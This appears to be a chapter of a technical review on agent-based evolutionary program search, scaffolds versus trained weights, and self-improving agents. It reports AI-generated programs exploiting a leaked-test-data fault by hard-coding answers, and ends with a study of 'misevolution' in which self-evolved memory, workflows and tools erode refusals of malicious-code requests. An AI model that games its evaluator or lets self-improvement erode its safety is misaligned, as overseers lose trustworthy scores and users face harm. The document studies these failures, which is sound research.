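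## AgenticEvolve and AgentDiscover: how much evolutionary machinery stronger agents need

In most of the searches described so far, the model writes each candidate in a single reply, without running it, and a fixed rule decides which earlier candidates the model sees next. Random sampling often does about as well as these searches, which suggests that the rule may matter less than what the model can do between scores. Two systems from October 2026 replace the single reply with a coding agent. AgenticEvolve keeps the islands and the archive but lets its agents run experiments before they submit a program. AgentDiscover also drops the fixed rule and lets the agent decide what to build on.

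### AgenticEvolve: an agent on every island

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, describe a search with three islands. One agent runs each island and stays in the same conversation throughout, so it can look back on its earlier attempts. It repeats four steps:

1. It edits its current program or one that it has fetched from the archive.
2. It may write and run up to ten scripts to test the program, for example on practice problems it has generated. It has no access to the evaluator or its test cases.
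3. It submits the program for scoring.
4. The software returns the score and a summary of the island's best programs, arranged in a MAP-Elites grid. From time to time the summary also lists strong programs from neighbouring islands.

The software decides which programs to list, but the agent chooses which to read and use.

One task was online bin packing, in which the program must put each item into a bin before seeing the next. The other was scheduling jobs in a workshop with ten machines so that they finish as little behind schedule as possible. The main control, No-analysis, removes only the second step. Both versions made 90 submissions per run. A third system, OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, writes each candidate in one reply and had 180 attempts.

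The table gives averages over five runs with small, cheap models. Lower scores are better, and the cost of a run is in brackets.

| Task | Model | AgenticEvolve | No-analysis | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing (% excess bins) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42 ($1.08) | 5.54 ($0.42) | 5.74 ($3.06) |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46 ($4.48) | 6.30 ($0.56) | 5.54 ($0.69) |
| | Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70 ($3.69) | 5.98 ($0.34) | 6.13 ($1.10) |
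| Scheduling (relative lateness) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.840 ($0.60) | 0.970 ($0.10) | 0.911 ($1.84) |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.847 ($1.47) | 0.928 ($0.14) | 0.931 ($0.48) |
| | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.820 ($1.72) | 0.981 ($0.13) | 0.978 ($0.64) |

Experiments improved the average in all six cases, and the improvement held on new test cases. Without experiments, the agents did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve, so a long memory and the freedom to choose parents seem to have added little on their own. However, five runs per group may have been too few to detect a moderate difference.

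AgenticEvolve cost about 3 to 13 times as much as No-analysis, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether No-analysis could catch up on the same budget. At equal cost, AgenticEvolve beat OpenEvolve with the DeepSeek and Qwen models and roughly matched it with GLM.

### What the agents did with their experiments

In one bin-packing run, the agent started from Best Fit, a rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. It simulated 400 sequences and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left. No item was smaller than 20, so nothing could ever fill those gaps. It then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free would eventually waste, and scored each bin for an item of size s by

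U(L) − U(L − s)

Suppose an item of size 40 could go into a bin with 58 units free or one with 75. Best Fit puts the item in the first and leaves a useless gap of 18. With the agent's values for U, the first bin scores 9.85 − 15.1 = −5.25 and the second scores 9 − 7 = 2, so the new rule puts the item in the second. The agent tuned these values on its own sequences before making its first submission, which cut the excess from 6.55% to 5.39%.

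Peng and colleagues also tested the system on 12 problems in which the agent had to recover the equation behind a set of data. AgenticEvolve recovered the structure of 11 equations for $6.54, while No-analysis recovered 6 for $12.12. No-analysis made 3,988 submissions and AgenticEvolve only 316, so on these problems more scores did not make up for the lack of experiments. SR-Scientist, a single agent without islands, also recovered 6 equations, at about the same cost as AgenticEvolve. This might be evidence that islands help, but the two systems differ in other ways and each ran only once per problem.

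One of the equations described a population P that grows with a periodic disturbance:

dP/dt = P(a + bP + c sin ωt)

The standard fitting software could not find the frequency ω from its usual starting point. AgenticEvolve's agents tried many values of ω, fitted the other constants to the data at each one, and kept the best. Two of the three islands submitted the exact equation on their first attempt. No evolution between submissions occurred on those two islands, because their agents had already rejected the alternatives in their own tests.

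The islands' contribution is harder to judge. The agents read about a quarter of the programs offered from neighbouring islands. Of the 215 submissions that agents made after reading one, 169 improved the island's best score, but only 29 improved the best score of the whole run. At least 36 were exact copies of a program the agent had read, which can help one island catch up without adding anything new. Peng and colleagues did not run the system without migration, and they leave open how much of the evolutionary structure an agent needs.

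### AgentDiscover: leaving the search to the agent

Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, give the whole search to a coding agent such as Claude Code. A database records every candidate, its score and parents, the ideas it used, and lessons from earlier work. The agent can run any query on the database, run experiments and write its own tools. When it submits a program, a separate server evaluates it and returns the score and the distance to the target.

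The agent ends its session when it has run out of promising ideas or when a fresh start would be cheaper. A new agent then starts with an empty context but the same database and tools. Resets save money because the model re-reads the conversation so far on every call. They may also help a search escape from a poor approach, since the new agent has not spent hours reasoning in its favour. When a search had stalled for more than five candidates, improvements were more frequent and larger after a reset. The evidence is only moderate because the agents largely decided when to stop.

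An optional meta agent reads the records of past sessions and writes advice on how to search. To test it, Farahbakhsh and colleagues copied unfinished runs at 15 points and added advice to one copy each time. The new search agent beat the previous best score within two candidates in 73% of cases with advice and 33% without. The adviser was Claude Opus 4.6 and the searcher was the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, so a searcher as strong as its adviser might gain less.

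### Comparisons at equal cost

The main equal-cost comparisons used Claude Opus 5 in every system. EvoX is an evolutionary system that can replace its own selection rule when progress stalls. CORAL, like AgentDiscover, lets coding agents choose what to build on, but keeps its records in ordinary files. The first task was to speed up a program on a simulated processor, with speed measured in clock cycles. The other tasks were past programming contests run by the Japanese website AtCoder. For these, the table shows where each program would have ranked among the original competitors.

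| Task | Budget | OpenEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor task (cycles) | $25 | 1,248 | 1,225 | 1,257 | 1,016 |
| Processor task (cycles) | $118 | 1,174 | 1,098 | 1,148 | 960 |
| AHC006 (place) | $120–200 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| AHC012 (place) | $120–200 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| AHC015 (place) | $120–200 | 15 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| AHC025 (place) | $120–200 | 37 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
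| AHC041 (place) | $120–200 | 10 | 31 | 1 | 1 |

ShinkaEvolve reached 1,156 cycles on the processor task. AgentDiscover reached 1,010 in a second run, still fewer than EvoX's 1,139. Farahbakhsh and colleagues repeated nine of their tasks in all, and AgentDiscover had the best average on every one.

On 11 other tasks, AgentDiscover led on seven and tied on four. Those comparisons limited each system to 100 candidates but did not equalise spending, which favours an agent that does a lot of work on each candidate.

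The results are strong evidence that AgentDiscover is the better system, but they don't show that removing the selection rule made it better. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute its lead to the agent's view of the whole search and its ability to experiment over many steps, but they did not test a version without experiments or one in which a fixed rule chose the parents. AgenticEvolve's control suggests that the experiments could account for much of the lead. CORAL's results also make a simple explanation less likely, since CORAL beat EvoX in all five contests but lost to EvoX in both runs of the processor task.

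### The case that new models absorb scaffolds

Both systems depend on models that can already plan, run code and correct mistakes. Earlier scaffolds had to organise these steps for the model. A developer can instead train the next model on tasks where testing code before answering earns a higher reward. If the new model then tests its code without instructions, the part of the scaffold that made it do so becomes redundant. On this view, each generation of models learns to do the useful things that the previous generation needed scaffolds for, so spending on evolving scaffolds gives only a temporary advantage.

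Training can also make a model less dependent on any particular scaffold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model performed well in scaffolds with different prompts and tools and links this to the variety of tools and environments in the model's training data.

The best evidence for absorption comes from *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), which tested agents on Kaggle machine-learning competitions with 24 hours for each attempt. Letting the model read files and run code itself produced by far the largest gain. The paper also compared four ways of choosing what to build on: nothing, the newest solution, the best solution, or a rule that balances high scores against neglected options. None did significantly better than any other.

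This is close to the comparison needed to separate the effects of selection and sampling, because the four versions range from independent attempts to a search that can return to weaker solutions. But each step could take up to six hours, so the lineages may have been too short for the benefit of cumulative selection to appear.

Brilliantov and colleagues found that Malena, a single long session with a few simple tools, did at least as well as the fixed search rules. With the model GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of four elaborate scaffolds built by other groups. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of those scaffolds had a higher average than Malena, though the difference was uncertain. Absorption predicts this pattern, since weaker models would still benefit from steps that stronger ones carry out unprompted.

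### Scaffold gains from one generation to the next

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the change more directly by comparing OpenCode, a full-featured coding scaffold, with mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from 18 tasks (6.00 percentage points) with Qwen3-Max to 8 (2.67 points) with the newer Qwen3.7-Max, though some of that drop could be noise. With DeepSeek models, OpenCode's lead was small for the oldest, larger for the middle ones, and only 0.6 points for the newest.

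A scaffold's lead can shrink because a stronger model fails fewer tasks, even if the model hasn't absorbed the scaffold. If a scaffold fixes a quarter of a model's failures, it adds 15 points to a score of 40% but only 5 to a score of 80%. The table therefore divides each gain by the share of tasks the model fails without the scaffold. It uses results that Hu and colleagues took from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, with mini-SWE-agent as the baseline.

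| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: gain in points | Share of failures removed | Claude 4 Sonnet: gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 9.60 | 20% | 4.07 | 12% |
| OpenHands | 13.60 | 29% | 5.47 | 16% |
| "Tools" | 10.40 | 22% | 7.47 | 21% |

Even with this correction, the first two scaffolds became less useful, while the usefulness of the entry listed only as "Tools" barely declined. This fits the idea that models absorb workflows more readily than tools, but the evidence is only suggestive because leaderboard entries can differ in other ways.

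The trend reversed on harder, less familiar tasks. ProgramBench requires an agent to write a whole program from scratch. Only the newest models consistently did better there with OpenCode, which added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models specifically on tasks like those in SWE-bench. If so, models absorb the benefits of scaffolds on the kinds of tasks they were trained on, and scaffolds remain useful for tasks not yet covered in training.

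Other measurements from 2026 also disagree:

- In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over long texts, the best scaffold added 38.5 points for the weakest model and 8 for the strongest. OpenCode lowered the strongest model's score from 60% to 40.5%.
- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes only 0.3% of the variation in success to the choice among three scaffolds, and 2.7% to the choice among three models.
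- Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points in success rates but up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task.
- In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), an automatically built scaffold lifted GPT-5.4-mini above the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four benchmarks.
- *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five scaffolds on small models. The best one's lead narrowed as models grew, but the spread among all five did not.

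Some gains from evolved scaffolds don't reflect skills that a model could absorb. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attributes 54% of the average gain to overfitting and 14% to using more computation on each task, which leaves about a third from other sources.

### What stays outside the weights

Weng thinks models may eventually take over many improvements now made in scaffolds, but that the interface to tools and outside information should remain. She compares this to prompt engineering, where special phrasings became less important as models improved but users still had to state their goals and constraints. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper predicts the same for tools, external memory, parallel attempts and separate checking. The evidence supports some of these more than others.

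The case for tools is the strongest. A model can learn when to run a program, but something outside the weights still has to run it. Letting the model run programs made the largest difference in Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments.

External memory mainly saves money in these studies. Malena, which carried its whole history in one conversation, cost $12.12 per run in model fees. A scaffold that started fresh sessions cost $1.95, but its results were worse. AgentDiscover's agents made 1.4 times as many calls before their first submission when they had to read their history from plain files. A badly designed memory can also hurt results. In Hu and colleagues' ProgramBench tests, compressing the conversation lowered scores by about 4 to 5 points, probably because it removed details the agent needed later.

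Four AgentDiscover agents working in parallel found good solutions sooner than one agent, but showed no clear advantage at the same total cost. Three parallel Malena sessions produced better solutions than one, but the system often failed to pick the best of them, so the final results were about the same as from a single session.

Independent checking becomes more important as agents improve. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that on a task about balancing workloads, some candidate programs printed the hidden test data. The server returned this output as feedback, and later candidates had the answers hard-coded. The score rose to 0.201, while the best program that didn't exploit the leak reached 0.153. The researchers fixed the fault by withholding the output and blocking the programs' access to the data. Weng likewise recommends keeping the evaluator and the permission controls outside the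 loop that changes the scaffold.

### Where the selection goes

Both systems still return the program with the highest score, and AgenticEvolve still keeps the best program in each cell of its grid. But the agent now does much of the selection itself when it chooses what to build on and what to submit.

AgentDiscover's records show some of these choices. Its agents wrote more than 2,500 database queries, and the most common kind listed how often they had tried each idea and the best score it had reached. Standard search rules use similar information. One of them, UCB1, picks the option with the highest value of

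average score + √(2 ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the search has tried that option and N is the total number of attempts. Suppose one idea has averaged 0.80 over 16 attempts and another 0.60 over 4. They get 1.41 and 1.82, so the rule picks the neglected one. AgentDiscover's agents could make the same trade-off, but no formula bound them to it. On one geometry problem, an agent noticed that all the best candidates had the same parent and returned to that parent instead of editing the current leader.

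Other selection happens before a candidate reaches the archive. Suppose a parent scores 50 and an agent drafts ten changes that would score 51 on average. It tests them privately and submits only the best, which scores 56. The archive shows one parent and one child, so Price's equation counts all 6 points as transmission bias, even though 5 of them came from the agent's choice among its drafts. A search can therefore appear to depend less on selection because its records leave out the rejected drafts.

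This also makes the search harder to inspect, because an agent's choices become visible only as it makes them, while a fixed selection rule can be read before the run begins. The agent's own account of its choices may also be wrong. AgentDiscover's database partly addresses this by keeping separate records of the parents an agent names and the programs it actually retrieved.

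## When the weights are trained as well

The searches described so far mostly leave the model's weights fixed. Other systems train the model as part of the search, and comparing the two gives an idea of how much a search loses by keeping the weights fixed. These systems also show how an evolved prompt or workflow can change a model permanently, since developers can train the model on the output it produced using that prompt or workflow.

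### Training on the problem being searched

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, add training to a search much like AlphaEvolve's. Each step goes as follows:

1. The software draws 32 parent programs from a database that can hold 10,000.
2. A small open-weight model writes 16 edited versions of each parent, or 512 in all.
3. The evaluator scores the new programs. A reply with no usable edit gets a negative score, and so does a copy of a program already in the database.
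4. The new programs enter the database, and GRPO updates the weights to make high-scoring edits more likely.

The penalty for copying is necessary because most edits to a good program make it worse. Without the penalty, the model could earn a high reward by returning the parent unchanged.

The same software can run without the training in the fourth step, so results with and without it can be compared directly. The table gives the best score from each run, averaged over three runs with a model of 8 billion parameters. The Hadamard problem is to fill a 29×29 matrix with +1s and −1s so that its determinant is as large as possible.

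| Problem | Better | Fixed weights, 100 steps | Trained weights, 65 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63595 | 2.63598 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9418 | 0.9444 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.5491 | 1.5210 |
| Hadamard matrix | higher | 0.5515 | 0.5696 |

Training helped on all four problems. With an even smaller model, it raised the circle-packing average from 2.10 to 2.35 in a third as many steps. On the Hadamard problem, however, that model averaged slightly higher with fixed weights and three times as many steps (0.492) than with training (0.481).

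Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed what the training rewards. Reinforcement learning normally raises the average score, but a search needs only one excellent solution. Their system, TTT-Discover, gives each solution the weight

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over solutions from the same parent)

where R is the solution's score and β sets how strongly the training favours the best ones. Training makes solutions with w above 1 more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose four solutions score 0, 0, 1 and 2, and β is 2. Their weights are 0.06, 0.06, 0.46 and 3.41. The third solution beats the average score of 0.75, so GRPO would encourage it, but TTT-Discover discourages it because the fourth is much better. The formula has the same form as relative fitness in Price's equation, which is a parent's number of offspring divided by the mean.

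A run generates 512 solutions at each of 50 steps, or 25,600 in total, and costs about $500 with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The next table compares it with two searches that generated as many solutions with the same model but kept its weights fixed. The last two rows show the running time of a program for graphics chips, in microseconds, and the score in a past AtCoder programming contest.

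| Problem | Better | Independent samples | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Chip program | lower | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
| AtCoder contest AHC039 | higher | 554,171 | – | 567,062 |

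TTT-Discover won every comparison, and its chip program also ran faster than the best human entry, which took 1,371 microseconds. OpenEvolve might have done better with a larger context window, because its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its reply. On the overlap problem, even independent sampling beat AlphaEvolve's published result of 0.380924.

### Training needs selection

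Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested what training and selection each contribute to the chip program. Some versions started every attempt from scratch, while others built on earlier solutions chosen by score. These are the running times of the best programs, in microseconds:

| | Every attempt from scratch | Builds on selected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained weights | 5,274 | 1,203 |

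Training alone made almost no difference. Selection alone made the program 2.6 times as fast, and adding training made it a further 1.7 times as fast. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern. When they trained the model but always started from the initial program, the results were worse than from their search with fixed weights. This is probably because a model almost never writes an excellent program from scratch in one attempt, so training rarely has one to reinforce.

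The training objective also mattered. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues combined selection with ordinary training on the average score, the time was 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than with fixed weights. These figures come from single runs, so only the large differences are informative.

### A written memory in place of training

A search with fixed weights can also learn from experience if the model keeps notes. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took both of these systems, removed the training and added a memory. At regular intervals, the model reads the latest results and writes two kinds of notes. Guidelines record practical lessons, such as how to avoid a certain error. Strategies record the ideas behind edits that raised the score. The software drops guidelines that have not come up again for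 a long time, and the model adapts the strategies to new parent programs.

| System and model | Problem | Better | Fixed weights | Trained weights | Fixed weights and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover, 120B | Minimum overlap | lower | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| TTT-Discover, 120B | First autocorrelation | lower | 1.50597 | 1.50287 | 1.50275 |
| TTT-Discover, 120B | Second autocorrelation | higher | 0.9537 | 0.9591 | 0.9608 |
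| ThetaEvolve, 8B | Second autocorrelation | higher | 0.9474 | 0.9469 | 0.9481 |
| ThetaEvolve, 8B | Third autocorrelation | lower | 1.5193 | 1.4930 | 1.4642 |
| ThetaEvolve, 8B | Hadamard matrix | higher | 0.5711 | 0.5764 | 0.5799 |

The memory beat training on every problem, with 83 to 85% less computation and about half the running time. This is good evidence that training is unnecessary for such results, but weaker evidence that memory is better, because Liu and colleagues took the figures for trained weights from the original papers instead of rerunning those systems. Results also vary between runs. On the second autocorrelation inequality, Wang and colleagues' best score with fixed weights was 0.9434, while Liu and colleagues got 0.9474, a difference larger than the memory's lead over training.

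The comparison also suggests that Wang and colleagues' test favoured training. If a trained search uses about six times as much computation, a fair test would give the fixed-weight search far more than 1.5 to 3 times as many steps. The extra steps might not have helped much, though, since the fixed-weight search's average on the third autocorrelation inequality barely changed between steps 65 and 100.

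Other searches have since passed TTT-Discover's record on the overlap problem. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports 0.380870 from a coding agent with no training, and *EvoDuet* (2026) reports 0.380859 from a system that started from a published solution it found on the web. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) proves that the true value is at least 0.37912. The recent records are within 0.00002 of each other, so this problem is no longer very useful for judging which method is best.

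### Evolving prompts and weights together

ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover train a model to solve one problem. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) introduces E-SPL, a method meant to make a model better at new problems. E-SPL evolves a population of system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives with every task) while reinforcement learning trains the weights.

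At each step, the model answers the same problems under several system prompts. The software ranks the prompts by their scores and updates a skill rating for each one, much like a chess rating. It uses ratings because the weights keep changing, so scores from early and later steps aren't comparable. A model that has read the answers and their scores then writes an edited version of the step's best prompt. Sometimes it also combines parts of several prompts.

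The second use is to train the weights, by comparing each answer only with other answers to the same problem under the same prompt. Suppose prompt A leads to a correct answer 7 times out of 8 and prompt B 2 times out of 8. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, a correct answer under A is 0.125 above its prompt's average and one under B is 0.75 above. The training therefore doesn't push the model towards answers written under the better prompt. It trains the model to do well with whatever advice the prompt contains, while selection among the prompts favors good advice.

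The evolved prompts contain explicit advice, such as when to use a particular counting technique or how to check a result on small cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the weights learn skills that are hard to put into words, such as carrying out a long calculation reliably. They base this mainly on reading the prompts, so it is a reasonable interpretation more than a measured result. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) supports this interpretation with a similar finding that knowledge stays in the scaffold when the rules are in the model's input during reinforcement learning.

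The joint method beat training alone on all four tests:

| Test | Weights only | Prompts and weights |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| HMMT 2025 | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| BeyondAIME, after training on easier problems | 38.8% | 45.1% |
| Answering questions with a search engine | 44.2% | 48.6% |

The first three are mathematics tests. Evolving only the prompts did better than training only the weights on two of them, in line with GEPA's results, but the joint method was better still, by a relative 6 to 13%. On the search task, evolving only the prompts reached just 34.0%. Scores from prompt evolution alone rose quickly and then levelled off. The joint method also beat a GRPO run that used the same amount of computation, and a run that first evolved the prompts and then trained the weights.

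In an ablation, E-SPL worked better when the original model wrote the prompt edits than when the model in training did. A constantly changing editing model made the search less stable, so even in this method the variation operator's weights stay fixed.

### Workflows that become training data

E-SPL uses its prompts and weights together. But MASS, the method in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), uses evolved text to change the weights and then discards the text. It evolves workflows for research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. A workflow is a text that tells the model how to divide a task among copies of itself. It gives each copy's role and instructions, what each must report back, and the order in which to call them.

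Each cycle has two stages. In the first, the weights are fixed. For each task, the model follows a workflow, compares the result with the best so far, keeps the better workflow and writes a new version. This is cumulative selection with a population of one, in which the model evaluates its own results.

In the second stage, the model runs each task's best workflow 18 times and compares the results in pairs. The software keeps the records of the best 15 runs, deletes the workflow from the start of each, and trains the model to reproduce what it did. The first cycle used 119 records from eight tasks, and the training took about 19 hours on six H100 chips. At the $2 per chip-hour that Epoch AI uses, the training cost about $230, not counting the search for workflows or the runs that supplied the records.

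After two cycles, Qwen3.6-27B often organised its work in this way without a workflow. It handed work to a copy of itself in 1 of 110 runs before the first cycle, 48 after the first and 87 after the second.

On three new research tasks, outside judges preferred the final model's work to the original's 69.9% of the time. Lee and colleagues also report that scores per output token were 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four public research benchmarks. That ratio can rise because the score rises or because the model writes less. On MLR-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, the score rose from 1.58 to 2.40. On the data-science benchmark DSBench it rose only from 0.473 to 0.482, so most of the improvement in the ratio must come from output that was at least 15% shorter. On Terminal-Bench, a test of general command-line work, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, which is within the variation between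 runs.

Much of the gain may not depend on workflows. In a separate test, a model trained on records of an agent working alone beat the original 64.0% of the time. A model trained on workflow records did so 68.3% of the time, with 31% fewer training tokens. Most of the test tasks had also supplied training data.

Training improved the model in its other two roles as well. Its judgements agreed with those of stronger models 73% of the time at first and 93% after two cycles. When the original model carried out the workflows, those written by the first-cycle model beat those written by the original model in 64% of comparisons, so the improver itself had got better. The second-cycle model beat the first-cycle model 60.8% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the first-cycle model against the original, but two cycles and three test tasks are too few to show that progress is speeding up.

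### How selection leaves a mark on the weights

Gradient descent only makes the text in the training data more probable, given the text that comes before it, so it cannot copy a workflow into the weights directly. A workflow affects the weights by changing what the model does, and selection affects them by determining which runs become training data.

Deleting the workflow from the records is essential, because the weights then have to change to make the behaviour it prompted likely. The training loss for an action is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that action. Without a workflow, the original model delegated work in about 1 in 110 runs. If delegation were a single choice with that probability, its loss would be log 110, or 4.7. With a workflow in the input that makes delegation 95% likely, the loss would be only 0.05, leaving almost nothing to learn.

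The clearest evidence that selection matters comes from a study that trained models on the edits from evolutionary searches. For *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran OpenEvolve with a large model on 371 tasks and collected about 157,000 edits. About 39% raised the parent's score and 41% lowered it. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the edits. In searches on the overlap problem, where lower scores are better, Qwen3-8B reached 0.4036 before this training. Training on only the edits that helped improved the score to 0.3812, while training on all of them worsened it to 0.4921. Gradient descent trains the model to imitate bad edits as well as good ones, so the benefit came from choosing the data.

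Developers normally discard the weights from a system like TTT-Discover once it has solved its problem. Wang and colleagues instead kept a model trained on circle packing, fixed its weights, and used it on other problems. It did better on average than the original model, so it had learned something general about improving programs.

AlphaEvolve's code only makes training more efficient, whereas training on selected work changes the model's behaviour. Such training also passes on whatever else the successful runs contained. *CoTrace* (2026) cites a warning that a successful run can still be a poor example, because it repeated steps without making progress, used leaked answers or exploited a mistake in the test.

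### The Baldwin effect

The Baldwin effect is the evolutionary process by which a learned behaviour later becomes innate. James Mark Baldwin proposed in the 1890s that learning could guide evolution even though animals do not pass on what they learn. First, animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive more often, so selection favours the ability to learn it. Then, because learning takes time and can fail, selection favours animals born with more of the behaviour.

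In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated how learning lets selection favor organisms whose genes are only partly right. Each organism had 20 switches, and only one of the roughly one million combinations was useful. Genes fixed some switches and left others open for the organism to set by trial and error. An organism with 10 switches correctly fixed and 10 open has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each guess, so with 1,000 guesses it succeeds about 62% of the time. Without learning, the same organism would be as unfit as one with every switch wrong.

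Researchers disagree about how much the effect matters in nature. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) notes that several influential textbooks on evolution do not mention Baldwin, while computer scientists often treat his idea as a major force. In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017), Fontanari and Santos argue that Hinton and Nowlan showed only the first step, that selection readily favours the ability to learn. They analyse the same model and find that the second step also occurs, and that learning can make it several orders of magnitude more likely.

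MASS resembles the Baldwin effect in that the model first needs a workflow to organise its work and later organises its work without one, but the mechanism is Lamarckian inheritance, the direct passing on of acquired traits. MASS records the behaviour and trains one model to repeat it. In the Baldwin effect, as *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* stresses, animals inherit the ability to learn and not what they have learned. The behaviour becomes innate only because some animals happen to have genes that bring them closer to it, and those animals leave more offspring. MASS has no population of models with different weights to select from.

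The behaviour also becomes built in for a different reason. In animals, the pressure exists because learning takes time and energy, while in MASS it comes from the researchers' decision to delete the workflow. E-SPL keeps its prompts, and nothing in its training specifically favours moving their advice into the weights.

A closer parallel would need many models with different initial weights. Each would train on a task, and the best learners would pass on only their initial weights, with small changes. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018) describes such a method for neural networks and contrasts it with a Lamarckian version that passes on the trained weights. Applying the method to large language models would mean training a whole population and discarding the trained weights in every generation. Direct training takes much less compute and carries over far more detail.

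### What fixed weights give up and what they keep

A search with fixed weights gives up skills that a model can learn through training but a prompt cannot convey. The size of this loss depends on the task. It was large when E-SPL's model had to use a search engine and in the experiments on SIA, which updates both scaffold and weights. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SIA scored 70.1% on a test of legal questions, compared with 50.0% when it changed only the scaffold. On mathematical constructions, a good written memory seems to make up for the lack of training. In *CoTrace*, training the weights helped in only one of two settings. A model with fixed weights also has to read its evolved instructions on every call, which uses extra tokens.

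In return, the search is cheap. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) looked for the largest number of 1s that fit in a table of 0s and 1s without any three rows and three columns having 1s at all nine intersections. It found the exact answer for three table sizes, at $15 to $30 for each size tried. TTT-Discover's $500 runs tackled different problems, so the prices don't measure relative efficiency. TTT-Discover cost less per program, about 2 cents compared with as much as 10 cents, but generated 25,600 programs, while Bhan and colleagues needed a few hundred.

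People can also check and correct the evolved text, as they can with GEPA's prompts. Zhang and colleagues found mistakes in some of E-SPL's evolved advice. One rule for finding the shortest route through a network was to pair up certain junctions "along efficient paths", which is too vague to guarantee the shortest total. They could replace it with the correct method by rewriting one sentence. Removing one bad lesson from trained weights while keeping the rest is much harder, although a developer can easily undo a whole round of training if they kept the old weights or used a method such as LoRA, which stores the changes separately.

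Finally, a search with fixed weights can use models that outsiders cannot train. Bhan and colleagues used Claude and Gemini models through their ordinary paid interfaces, while TTT-Discover, ThetaEvolve and MASS needed open weights. Researchers outside the companies that own the strongest closed models often have to choose between searching around one of those models and training a weaker open one.

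## Safety changes measured in agents that revise their own memory, tools and workflows

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A search with fixed weights leaves that training intact, but the agent built around the model may still stop refusing. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had improved themselves and compared some of them with their earlier versions. They call an unintended, harmful result of self-improvement "misevolution" and say it can occur when an agent retrains its model, adds to its memory, creates or imports tools, or revises its workflow.

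Only retraining changes the weights. In that part of the study, the models became less safe after training on tasks they had generated themselves. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

### Memory, workflows and tools

To test memory, Shao and colleagues used SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts. It worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The researchers then gave it RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code. Without the strategies in its input, the agent refused 159 requests and fully carried out one. With them, it refused 87 and carried out 33.

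The workflow test used AFlow, which searches over workflows written as code. The search started from a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and ran for 20 iterations on ordinary programming problems. The best workflow made three attempts and had the model combine them. In one case, when combining the attempts, the model chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation, apparently because the first was more detailed.

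For tools, the researchers wrote 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent must first unpack an archive and may save a tool for doing so. It must then unpack a second archive, which might contain a file path designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 56 to 76% of pairs.

| Route | System and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
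| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Tools | tool-making agent, eight models | second tasks handled unsafely | no baseline | 65.5% |

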